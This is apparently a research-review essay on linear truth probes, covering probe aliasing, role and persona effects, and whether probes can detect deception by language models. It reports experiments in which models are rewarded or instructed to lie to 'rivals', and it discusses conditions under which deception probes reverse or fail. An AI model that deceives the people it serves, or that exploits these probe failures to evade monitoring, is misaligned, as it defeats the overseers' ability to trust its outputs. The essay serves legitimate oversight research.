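Suppose two researchers have the same activations, recorded while a model answers yes-no questions truthfully. One labels each activation with the right answer, and the other with the answer the prompt calls for. Their labels are identical, so the same training procedure gives both the same direction w, which the first calls a truth probe and the second an assigned-answer probe. Testing w on more questions of the same kind cannot show who is right, because the labels agree there too. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

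The labels come apart once the prompt calls for a false answer. With only two possible answers, the assigned answer is then always the opposite of the right one. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random example whose right answer is "Yes", and s₀ its score on one whose right answer is "No". Counting ties as half, the probe's AUROC as a measure of truth is

AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

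To grade the same scores as a measure of the assigned answer, we swap the two groups:

AUROC(assigned) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

In deceptive contexts, the labels guarantee that the two AUROCs sum to one, whatever the model computes internally. Jayabahu checked this in 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error, but the check only tests the code.

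The identity matters for interpreting a truth probe that scores below chance on a lying model. If the model had lost the information, the probe's AUROC would be about 0.5, whereas a probe that tracks the assigned answer would score near 0. Jayabahu cites two groups that report average AUROCs of about 0.37 for deception probes. Such scores don't by themselves show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the earlier results.

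Identical labels don't show that a probe measures the assigned answer, either. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) had already noted this ambiguity in models trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. A probe trained on contexts where such a model was truthful could have learned either the correct answer or "what the model will output". In contexts where the model was untruthful, probes on later layers sometimes followed the output, while most probes on the middle layers did not.

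Probes trained on bare statements have a milder form of this problem, because no prompt assigns an answer during training. But an ordinary assistant should endorse every statement labelled true, so these data cannot rule out that the probe measures what the assistant should endorse rather than what is true.

### What happens to the consultants' scores

Half of the consultants arguing about Mercury and Venus defend the right answer, and half defend the wrong one. These groups are the truth arm and the falsehood arm of the experiment. After each argument, a researcher applies the probe to two statements, one for each planet. The researcher repeats this for many such questions and computes how often the true statement scores higher than the false one.

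A readout that follows the assigned answer has an AUROC of 1 in the truth arm and 0 in the falsehood arm. Suppose it gives 2 to the statement the consultant defends and −2 to the other. When the researcher pools the arms, half the true statements and half the false ones score 2, and the rest score −2. A random true statement then scores higher than a random false one a quarter of the time, lower a quarter of the time and the same half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. A probe that found nothing would get the same result, so a researcher could easily conclude that the consultants didn't know the answers.

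Pooling the two arms can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose the readout also responds weakly to truth, adding 1 to every true statement and subtracting 1 from every false one. True statements now score 3 in the truth arm and −1 in the falsehood arm, while false ones score −3 and 1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four comparisons between a true and a false statement.

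| What the readout follows | Truth arm | Falsehood arm | Arms pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assigned answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mostly the assigned answer, weakly truth | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This readout scores the false statement higher every time a consultant defends it, even though its AUROC of 0.75 looks like partial knowledge. Those are the only cases where anyone needs the probe to tell whether the consultant knew the statement was false. Scoring each arm separately avoids both mistakes.

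### The ally and rival game

Jayabahu tested the argument with a small game. In one example, the system prompt states that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and gives a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model replies with a single letter. It should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so the assigned answer is K for an ally and L for a rival. The letters change from trial to trial so that the assigned answer isn't always the same letter.

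Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning. In the main version, they earned 1 point for a truthful answer to an ally and 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival, and were penalised for the opposite behaviour. Other models received no such training, only an instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu collected 1,000 trials per run and trained logistic-regression probes to predict the true value from the activations just before the answer. One probe was trained only on ally trials and the other on both ally and rival trials. Jayabahu then scored both on about 150 new rival trials.

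| Model and how it came to deceive | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
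| Mistral 7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

These are AUROCs for truth at the final layer. In the first five rows, the ally-trained probe's truth ranking for rivals is almost entirely reversed, although another probe on the same activations can rank them perfectly. On Gemma, the reversal appears only late in the network. The ally-trained probe still works at layer 16, begins to fail around layers 24 to 26, and in one run has an AUROC of 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues' findings on middle and later layers, and suggests that the choice of layer can determine which of the two properties a probe follows.

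The last two rows did not reverse. These models answered allies truthfully but gave every rival the same value, so about half of their answers to rivals happened to be false. The assigned answer for rivals was still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that followed it should have scored near 0. This may be because late-layer probes respond partly to truth and partly to the answer the model is about to give. An answer that never varies would add the same amount to every rival score, so only truth would affect the ranking. In the rewarded models that lied to every rival, the model's own answer matched the assigned answer, so those results cannot show which of the two the probe followed.

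Jayabahu found that neither a model's rate of lying nor its confidence in its answers was enough to predict when a probe would reverse. An instructed Mistral model deceived every rival, yet its ally-trained probe still scored 0.970, though this model also answered allies truthfully only 53% of the time. At the final layer, the probe reversed in every model that was truthful to at least 98% of allies and deceived at least 99% of rivals. A consultant that reliably defends whatever answer it receives behaves much more like these models than the ones that gave rivals a constant answer.

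### Truth as an exclusive-or

Training on both roles works because it makes the labels disagree. It also imposes a stricter requirement on the activations. Write the assigned answer as a = 0 or 1, and the role as r = 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival:

| Assigned answer a | Role r | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (ally) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 (ally) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 (rival) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 (rival) | 0 |

The true value is 1 when exactly one of a and r is 1. This is the exclusive-or of a and r, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. Suppose some score ua + vr + b were positive whenever the true value is 1 and negative whenever it is 0. The two rows with a true value of 1 require u + b > 0 and v + b > 0, which add up to u + v + 2b > 0. The other two rows require b < 0 and u + v + b < 0, which add up to u + v + 2b < 0 and so contradict the first sum.

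If the activations contained only the assigned answer and the role, as two separate features, no linear probe could identify the truth for both allies and rivals. A linear probe that succeeds on both must use either a stored copy of the true value or a feature that the model computed by combining the assigned answer and the role.

Jayabahu's results don't quite show this, because the records include the mixed-trained probe's scores on new rival trials but not on new ally trials. An ally-trained probe with its sign reversed would also do well on rival trials but would fail on ally trials. This explanation is unlikely, because the cosine similarity between the ally-trained and mixed-trained directions was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer of four reward-trained models, and a reversed direction would give −1.

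In a consultancy experiment, the counterpart of the game's role is whether the consultant's assigned answer is right. If the prompt names only the answer to defend, the model can represent whether that answer is right only by judging it for itself. Recovering the truth in both arms would therefore be stronger evidence of the model's own judgment than recovering it in the game, where the system prompt reveals the true value.

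### A copied value, an inferred value, and use

In the game, the probe may be reading a copy of the value given in the prompt. On Gemma, the mixed-trained probe reached 1.000 by layer 4, which fits that explanation. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to infer the value. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is itself an exclusive-or of two facts in the prompt: which queue is longer, and whether the rule uses "fewer" or "more".

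On an instructed Gemma model, probes could read each of these two facts perfectly at layers 8 and 16, while a probe for the bit stayed near chance. By layer 24, the probe for the bit reached 1.000. The linear probe evidently did not compare the two facts itself, since it failed at layers where both were readable. But this model gave false answers to only 54.5% of rivals and correct answers to 73.3% of allies. Three attempts to train a model by reward on this version failed, so nobody has yet shown the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 in a reliable deceiver that must work out the truth for itself.

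The mixed-trained probe also had about 700 training examples, while the ally-trained one had 350. More ally trials could not have made the two labels differ, but without a comparison at equal size we can't say how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The method also needs labelled examples of deception. Oversight experimenters have these because they chose the wrong answers themselves, but someone monitoring a deployed model may not.

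Finally, a probe can recover information that the model does not use. Jayabahu added each direction to the activations at layer 32 of Gemma to see whether it changed the answers. On the reward-trained model, the mixed-trained direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. On the instructed model, when the true value was 1, pushing along the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the mixed-trained direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. The mixed-trained direction therefore had less influence on the answers, even though it measured truth better. This could be because the ally-trained direction is closer to the model's upcoming answer, but the experiment does not rule out that it biased the model towards "1" in some other way.

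### Retraining a probe for each prompt

Aliasing also makes it harder to compare prompts. If researchers train a new probe for each prompt, a change in the score may come from the activations or from the probe. Jayabahu separated these two sources using 15 versions of an instruction about rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to lie without exception. All 15 were tested on Llama 3.1 8B with the same weights.

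A frozen probe, trained on the ally trials of one reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials from the other 14 prompts. Probes retrained on each prompt's ally trials scored anywhere from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. Without the frozen probe's results, the low scores would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. The gap was largest under the most forceful instruction, where the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both classified new ally trials with 100% accuracy, so a researcher testing only on truthful contexts could not have known that the retrained probe would fail on rivals.

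Differences in behaviour do not explain the spread in probe scores. Two of the prompts produced almost the same rate of lying, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their retrained probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Frozen probes can fail too. When Jayabahu applied mixed-trained directions from the game with stated values to the version with inferred values, the AUROC on the reward-trained Gemma fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether a direction keeps its meaning in a new context, and a retrained probe tests whether the information is still there. A claim about what an arguer knows needs the frozen-probe test, but failing that test alone does not show that the knowledge has disappeared.

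### Negated statements and the polarity of truth

The same structure had already turned up in a simpler setting, with negated statements in place of rivals. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements containing "not". They describe an activation with two directions. In the notation that Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, use for their model,

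activation ≈ μ + τg + τpq,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity: 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector q is a polarity-sensitive one, along which true statements lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the other if they are negated.

Among affirmative statements, the difference between the true and false averages is 2(g + q). Among negated ones, it is 2(g − q). A difference-of-averages probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore points along g + q, and on negated statements its score separates true from false by

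2(g + q) · (g − q) = 2(|g|² − |q|²).

If q is longer than g, the result is negative and the probe scores true negated statements below false ones. For example, if g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2), the probe's direction is (1, 2), and a true negated statement scores 6 points below a false one. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves the direction g, which in this example scores true statements above false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated.

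Jayabahu compares polarity to the role in the game and the polarity-sensitive direction to the assigned answer. Under that analogy, an ally-trained probe reverses when the assigned answer is more prominent than truth in the activations. This would explain why reversal depends on the layer, but it is a simplified model that Jayabahu did not fit to the game. Bao and colleagues found that transfer to negated statements improves in more capable models. One possible explanation, based on the formula, is that the general component grows relative to the polarity-sensitive one.

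Bürger and colleagues used this idea to build a classifier called TTPD (training of truth and polarity direction). According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), TTPD finds one direction that predicts truth and another that predicts polarity, projects each activation onto both, and combines the two numbers into a probability. *Truth is Universal* reports that TTPD was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on realistic scenarios in which Llama 3 8B itself produced lies. On those scenarios, logistic regression was 79% accurate and contrast-consistent search was 73% accurate.

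The result on lies is encouraging, because a direction that tracked the model's intended output would have classified those statements as true. It does not establish whether the direction tracks truth when a model argues for an assigned answer. The negated statements in the training set help separate truth from polarity, but the set has no assigned answers, so it cannot separate truth from those. Bürger has also acknowledged that the general direction may be a combination of several features, and that only tests under many more changes of context could show otherwise. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which tested one such change, probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and probes trained on sycophancy failed on factual truth.

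### What "flip" means under deceptive instructions

Long and colleagues studied a situation closer to arguing an assigned answer. They gave models factual statements and asked for a one-word verdict, "True" or "False". They used three prompts, which described an honest assistant, a neutral one, and a dishonest one that must assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time under the neutral prompt and 10% under the dishonest one.

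Compliance with the instruction to answer incorrectly varied a lot. Gemma 2 9B still answered 44% of negated statements correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 92% of affirmative ones correctly, so it mostly did not follow the instruction. The answer the prompt calls for and the answer the model gives are therefore different labels in these data.

Long and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations just before the verdict to predict the instructed output. Accuracy was high under all three prompts and peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They conclude that one boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed output under every prompt, so the factual signal remains and later layers change only the word chosen.

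These probes can't establish that, though it may be true. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed output is the opposite of the truth for every statement. Swapping all the labels turns the direction w into −w and leaves the accuracy unchanged, so a probe for the instructed output and a probe for truth have the same accuracy, which is the same aliasing as before with the sign reversed. Long and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each prompt, and three successful probes need not share a boundary, as the retrained probes in the game showed.

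"Flip" could refer only to the labels, since the correct output under one prompt is the incorrect output under another. In that case, the probe's direction reverses because the researcher reversed its targets, even if the activations stay the same.

A stronger claim would be that the model's representation of truth reverses, so that true statements move to where false ones used to be. Long and colleagues' main evidence that the representation changes comes from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, few of them active at once. They averaged the features over a whole dataset and compared the averages across prompts. The averages for the honest and neutral prompts stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while those for the deceptive prompt diverged sharply, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama.

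The average activation over a dataset doesn't show whether a model still separates true statements from false ones in the same way. If the deceptive prompt swapped the activations of true and false statements in a balanced dataset, the average would stay the same despite the complete reversal. If the prompt instead moved every activation in the same direction and by the same amount, the average would change, but any fixed linear probe would rank the statements exactly as before.

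The individual features that "flip" in the study have a similar limitation. One at layer 16 of Llama is active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 mainly under the deceptive prompt. A feature that switches on with the instruction, for true and false statements alike, indicates which role the prompt assigned but not which statements the model treats as true in that role.

To test for a reversal of truth itself, a researcher would train a probe under the neutral prompt, freeze it, and apply it under the deceptive one. A score near 0 would mean that true and false had changed places. In the nearest existing result, Jayabahu applied a frozen probe to Llama 3.1 8B under 14 different instructions about rivals. The probe's score never fell below 0.875, although in that game the model could find the true value in its prompt.

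## Evidence that the readout changes with the role a model plays

In Jayabahu's game, a model that deceives a rival plays a character who knows the true value and hides it. A model prompted to argue an assigned answer may instead play a character who sincerely believes that answer. In that case, if a truth direction measures what the current character believes, its readout should favour the assigned answer, even though the model retains the right answer and is not hiding it.

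### Models as simulators of speakers

Language models learn from text by many authors who disagree with one another, but a single document usually has one author whose statements are consistent. A model can predict the next sentence better if it infers what that author believes. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy version, an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Halfway through a new article, a linear probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

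It makes little sense to ask what this network itself believes about a disputed proposition. Andreas argues that the same is true of a language model trained on text by people who disagree, and that only the individual authors it simulates have beliefs. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, take a similar view of chatbots. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the champions, they describe it as playing a helpful person from 2018, who would believe this. They say a model that misleads a car buyer is playing a dishonest dealer and has no "true authentic voice" underneath. Their account covers models before fine-tuning, and they accept that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down afterwards.

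Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to finished assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds that post-training ties a model only loosely to its usual character. A default belief would then be the belief of one persona among many, though an unusually stable one.

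*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to truth directions. Under its persona hypothesis, reliable sources tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model may group them into a "truthful persona" and represent whether the current text comes from it. Fine-tuning Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers reduced it to 10%. Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic by simulated agents, some of whom used the wrong meaning of an operator. A probe better predicted whether the model would answer truthfully on new operators when some agents were reliable throughout than when each was reliable on different operators. If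 models learn about truth this way, a truth direction may partly indicate what kind of speaker is talking. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know what features the model uses to group truthful speakers, or whether those features are spurious.

This evidence doesn't settle what a probe should find when a model plays a consultant who argues for Mercury. An author can know that a character is wrong. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C, which could be the character's mistake or the author's. To write a mistaken character well, a model may need to represent both the fact and the character's belief. If the truth direction represents the character's belief, its readout should depend on whether the model plays the sincere champion of Mercury or the cynical advocate, whereas if it represents the author's information, the readout should favour Venus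 in both cases.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, balanced sets of yes-no questions. Each question appeared twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and they recorded the activation at that last word. They trained a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then applied it after various conversations.

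They summarise the result with a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the score the probe gives answer a to question q, before σ turns it into a probability. The factual answer to question i is aᵢ⁺ and the non-factual one is aᵢ⁻. If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 3, so a shift that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin. A negative margin means that non-factual answers score higher overall, though not necessarily on every question.

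In the first test, the user tells Gemma that it is opposite day and that it should reverse its answers. Two example questions with false replies follow. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Both results appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B too.

A person playing this game still knows that the Earth is smaller than the Sun. The reversal therefore fits a direction that tracks the answer the prompt calls for better than one that measures the character's belief. Lampinen and colleagues similarly suspected that their direction tracked the behaviour Gemma treated as correct. They trained a new direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that the true answer and the required answer differed in some of the training data. This is the same remedy as Jayabahu's training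 on both allies and rivals. Lampinen and colleagues used the new direction in all their later probing tests except where they say otherwise.

### Conversations that reverse the readout

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. After each conversation, the margin on general facts was roughly what it had been before, but the margin on questions about the conversation's topic was negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way:

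| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of model it is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

These percentages are the accuracy of Gemma's own answers. The new direction could follow the truth on opposite day, when almost all of Gemma's answers were wrong, but it failed on the topics of these conversations. The original direction, trained without opposite day, gave similar results on these topics. Training a direction to separate truth from the required answer in opposite-day prompts therefore did not make it separate them in these conversations.

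The reversal was present in every layer where the probe could reliably read general facts, starting about a third of the way through the network, so reading an earlier layer would not have solved the problem. In Jayabahu's game, by contrast, the ally-trained probe still worked in Gemma 2's middle layers and failed only in later ones.

Two things weaken the evidence from the stability of general facts. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general questions after these conversations, which favours layers where those classifications are stable. Gemma was also less accurate on the topic questions before any conversation. It got 22% of the chakra questions wrong, compared with 1% of the general ones, and a weakly held answer may be easier to change.

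### One model on both sides of an argument

In the experiment most like a debate, Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, with one saying they are and the other denying it. Gemma took each role in turn, and the researchers measured the margin on the consciousness questions as the script proceeded. After a few turns, the margin began to swing back and forth with the role, so that the readout for the same question and the same two answers reversed depending on which side Gemma was playing.

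This is hard to explain as a lasting change of mind. By the later turns, Gemma's context contains both sides' arguments. If they had persuaded Gemma, the readout should have settled on one side or drifted towards the middle, but it kept returning. In a similar test, Lampinen and colleagues extended the chakras conversation with a message saying that the model was under evaluation and asking it to review its replies, followed by a reply that criticised the earlier ones. That one exchange moved the margin on chakra questions much of the way back, but not above zero.

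The swing also shows that the readout does not simply follow the truth, because whether Gemma is conscious does not change between turns. This holds whichever answer is correct, which matters because the labels are disputable. Lampinen and colleagues count a model's denial of subjective experience as factual, although that question is much less settled than the temperature of Venus.

If a consultant's readout behaved this way, it would follow the assigned answer. A researcher who tested only consultants assigned wrong answers might then conclude that the consultants had come to believe those answers. But several differences make it uncertain whether a consultant's readout would behave this way.

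One possible explanation is that "you" may refer to the character Gemma is playing. A typical question in the consciousness set is "Do you experience qualia?", where qualia are subjective experiences. When Gemma plays the copy that claims to be conscious, the right answer could change because the question may be about that character, who may well be conscious within the script. This can't happen with the question of whether Mercury or Venus is hotter. It also doesn't explain everything in the chakras conversation, at least for questions about chakras themselves, but that conversation has only one side.

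Each time the role changes, the latest message also changes sides, so the readout might follow whatever Gemma has just read rather than the role it plays. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the latest message the same and presenting it once as the model's own and once as the user's. If the role is responsible, the readout should move much more when the message is the model's own.

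Finally, both copies in the script argue as if they mean it, so each role says what it believes, and the readout could follow either the argument or the belief. A consultant's prompt may make the assignment explicit, so the most natural character is someone who defends a position for the sake of the exercise. Adding a copy that argues for consciousness while privately rejecting it would show which one the readout follows.

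### Scripts, stories and steering

Gemma didn't write the replayed conversations, so Lampinen and colleagues also repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. They changed the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The readout reversed much as before. Presenting the words as the model's own is therefore enough to reverse the readout, even if the model didn't choose them. For oversight research, this suggests that a probe applied to another model's transcript could give similar results to one applied to an arguer's own words, though the comparison covers only one conversation.

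Stories shifted the readout much less than conversations did. In the story test, the user asks for a story and the model replies with one. The readout on related questions hardly moved after a story about a civilisation living inside the Sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious, but still much less than after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to role, because the model speaks as the character in a conversation, whereas a story is openly fiction. The stories also differ from the conversations in content and number of turns, which could contribute to the difference. If role explains it, a consultant whose prompt describes the debate as an exercise might show a smaller shift than one that speaks as a believer.

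The effect may grow with model size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little. A small model may just be worse at using a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues could not run the conversation tests on Qwen3 14B, because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

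Probes trained with contrast-consistent search were no more stable. The results cover the 70 of 100 trained probes that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. Without a conversation, these 70 were usually better than chance on the topic questions. After a conversation, they were often at or below chance, and many also failed on general facts.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether adding a direction to the activations changed Gemma's answers. They used a different direction, trained to predict from the activations just before the answer whether "Yes" was correct. On the chakra questions, adding it pushed Gemma towards "Yes" when there was no conversation and towards "No" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. The same direction can therefore affect a model's answers differently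 depending on the conversation, but this experiment does not show that the directions read after the answer have any causal effect.

### Liberal and conservative personas

A single sentence can also change a truth readout. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told models to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". They studied Llama 3.1 8B most closely and repeated the work on seven other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on thousands of uncontroversial true and false statements based on Wikipedia, with no persona in the prompt. They then froze the probes and used them to read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied.

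They tested three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B: logistic regression on the whole activation, logistic regression on eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and a probe built from the representations of words such as "true" and "incorrect". On ordinary statements the probes had not seen, accuracy was 94% to 99% without a persona and stayed high with either persona. The autoencoder probe's accuracy dropped the most, from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

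The same probes gave different results for each persona on 360 controversial claims about topics such as climate change, election integrity and COVID-19. Half the claims were expected to appeal to liberals and half to conservatives. For liberal claims, the logistic-regression probe gave a median probability of "true" of 86% without a persona and 98% with the liberal one. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three probes. Conservative claims received higher probabilities under the conservative persona than under the liberal one. The two sets of claims moved in opposite directions, so an overall shift towards "true" or "false" can't explain the results.

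The readouts broadly matched the model's output. Even with the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 8B rarely took some positions, such as denying climate change, and many conservative claims still scored as false. Across the eight models, the difference between personas was near zero in early layers and appeared about 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. The logistic-regression probe gave one result that was significantly in the wrong direction, on conservative claims in Gemma 3 4B.

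Kozlowski and colleagues argue that a persona changes how concepts relate to each other, as well as moving statements along a fixed truth direction. To measure this, they built directions for pairs of opposites separately under each persona. Without a persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no correlation with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). Words closer to "good" were also closer to "liberal" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75) and closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79).

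These results don't establish that a probe tracks truth on ordinary facts and opinion on controversial ones. Its accuracy on ordinary facts shows that it still works under a persona, but not whether it measures truth, the persona's beliefs, or the answer the persona is about to give. Liberals and conservatives agree that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film, so a probe that measured any of the three would stay accurate on such facts. The same applies to Lampinen and colleagues' general questions, because a character who believes in chakras need not think that sound travels through a vacuum.

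For the controversial set, GPT-5-mini predicted which side would endorse each statement, and Kozlowski and colleagues treat these predictions as hypotheses, not as truth labels. The results on this set therefore show that the readout moves with the persona, but not how often it moves away from the truth.

### Context that should make no difference

Some of the movement may have nothing to do with roles. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a probe's output for a hypothesis changes when another sentence comes before it. One hypothesis is that New York's shortest days are in June, and one relevant premise is that New York lies in the northern hemisphere. The premise effect is the change that the relevant premise causes:

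premise effect = p(hypothesis after premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

Schouten and colleagues then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, and divided the size of the resulting change in the probe's output by the size of the premise effect. A score of 0 means the irrelevant text made no difference, and a score of 1 means it changed the output as much as the relevant premise did.

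On science questions in Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe trained without premises scored 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. It still classified 93% of hypotheses correctly when the relevant premises were present. Training with premises reduced the two scores to 0.52 and 0.58. The scores measure the size of each change but not its direction, so they don't show whether the changes are random or consistently favor one answer. A change in the readout that follows the model's role turn after turn is more informative than a change alone, but its size still needs to be compared with the effect of irrelevant text of the same length.

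The claims in an argument can also affect a probe's readout, whoever makes them. After instruction tuning, the later layers of OLMo 7B, another open model, responded more strongly to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. When they moved the representation of a premise along the truth direction in Llama 2 13B, the readout of the hypothesis changed in the expected direction by up to about ten percentage points. A consultant's opening claims about Mercury could therefore influence how the model represents a later sentence about Venus, even if the model does not take on the role of someone who believes those claims.

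The readout also depends on where in the conversation it is taken. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on plain statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but poorly when the conversation continued after it. Ending each conversation with a request to check it for lies greatly improved the results. A request to count its letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending. When a model argues an assigned answer, a low score at the end of a long speech may mean only that the reading was taken too far from the claim. Placing the sentence about Venus at the end avoids this problem.

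### Several beliefs at once

A model might represent a character's belief and the facts at the same time. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested this with short stories and Mistral 7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about what the jug contains, and gave the statement one label for whether it is true in the story and another for whether Noor believes it.

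They trained probes on the outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens, instead of on the residual stream. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true in the story. Most heads carried no information about Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy. For some heads, a single probe could also distinguish all four combinations of the two labels.

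Noor's belief matches the facts when she sees the swap and is the opposite when she doesn't. This is the same exclusive-or structure as in the ally and rival game, so a linear probe can succeed only if the model already represents Noor's belief or combines the facts with whether she saw the swap.

A direction that predicts a character's belief may have little effect on the model's answers when added to its activations. On stories where the character holds a false belief, Mistral normally answered 33% of questions about that belief correctly. Adding the direction for the character's belief changed this to 30%. Adding instead the direction for statements that the character believes but that are false in the story raised it to 66%, but lowered accuracy on stories with true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

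So when a model argues for Mercury and the readout favours Mercury, the model could still represent Venus as the hotter planet along another direction. However, Noor is a character in a story told by someone else, and the story states what is in the jug. Zhu and colleagues' results don't show that a model keeps both beliefs available when it speaks as the mistaken character and must supply the facts from its own knowledge.

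### What a moving readout can mean

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, in which Gemma's representations adapt to the part it is playing without a deeper change in what it knows. The two-sided argument supports this over a lasting change of belief, but it does not rule out a temporary one, in which the model treats the claim as true while it plays the role. On the simulator account, only characters have beliefs, and those beliefs last only as long as the character does, so a temporary change of belief may not be a real alternative to role-play. The distinction matters more to a researcher who thinks the model also has knowledge of its own.

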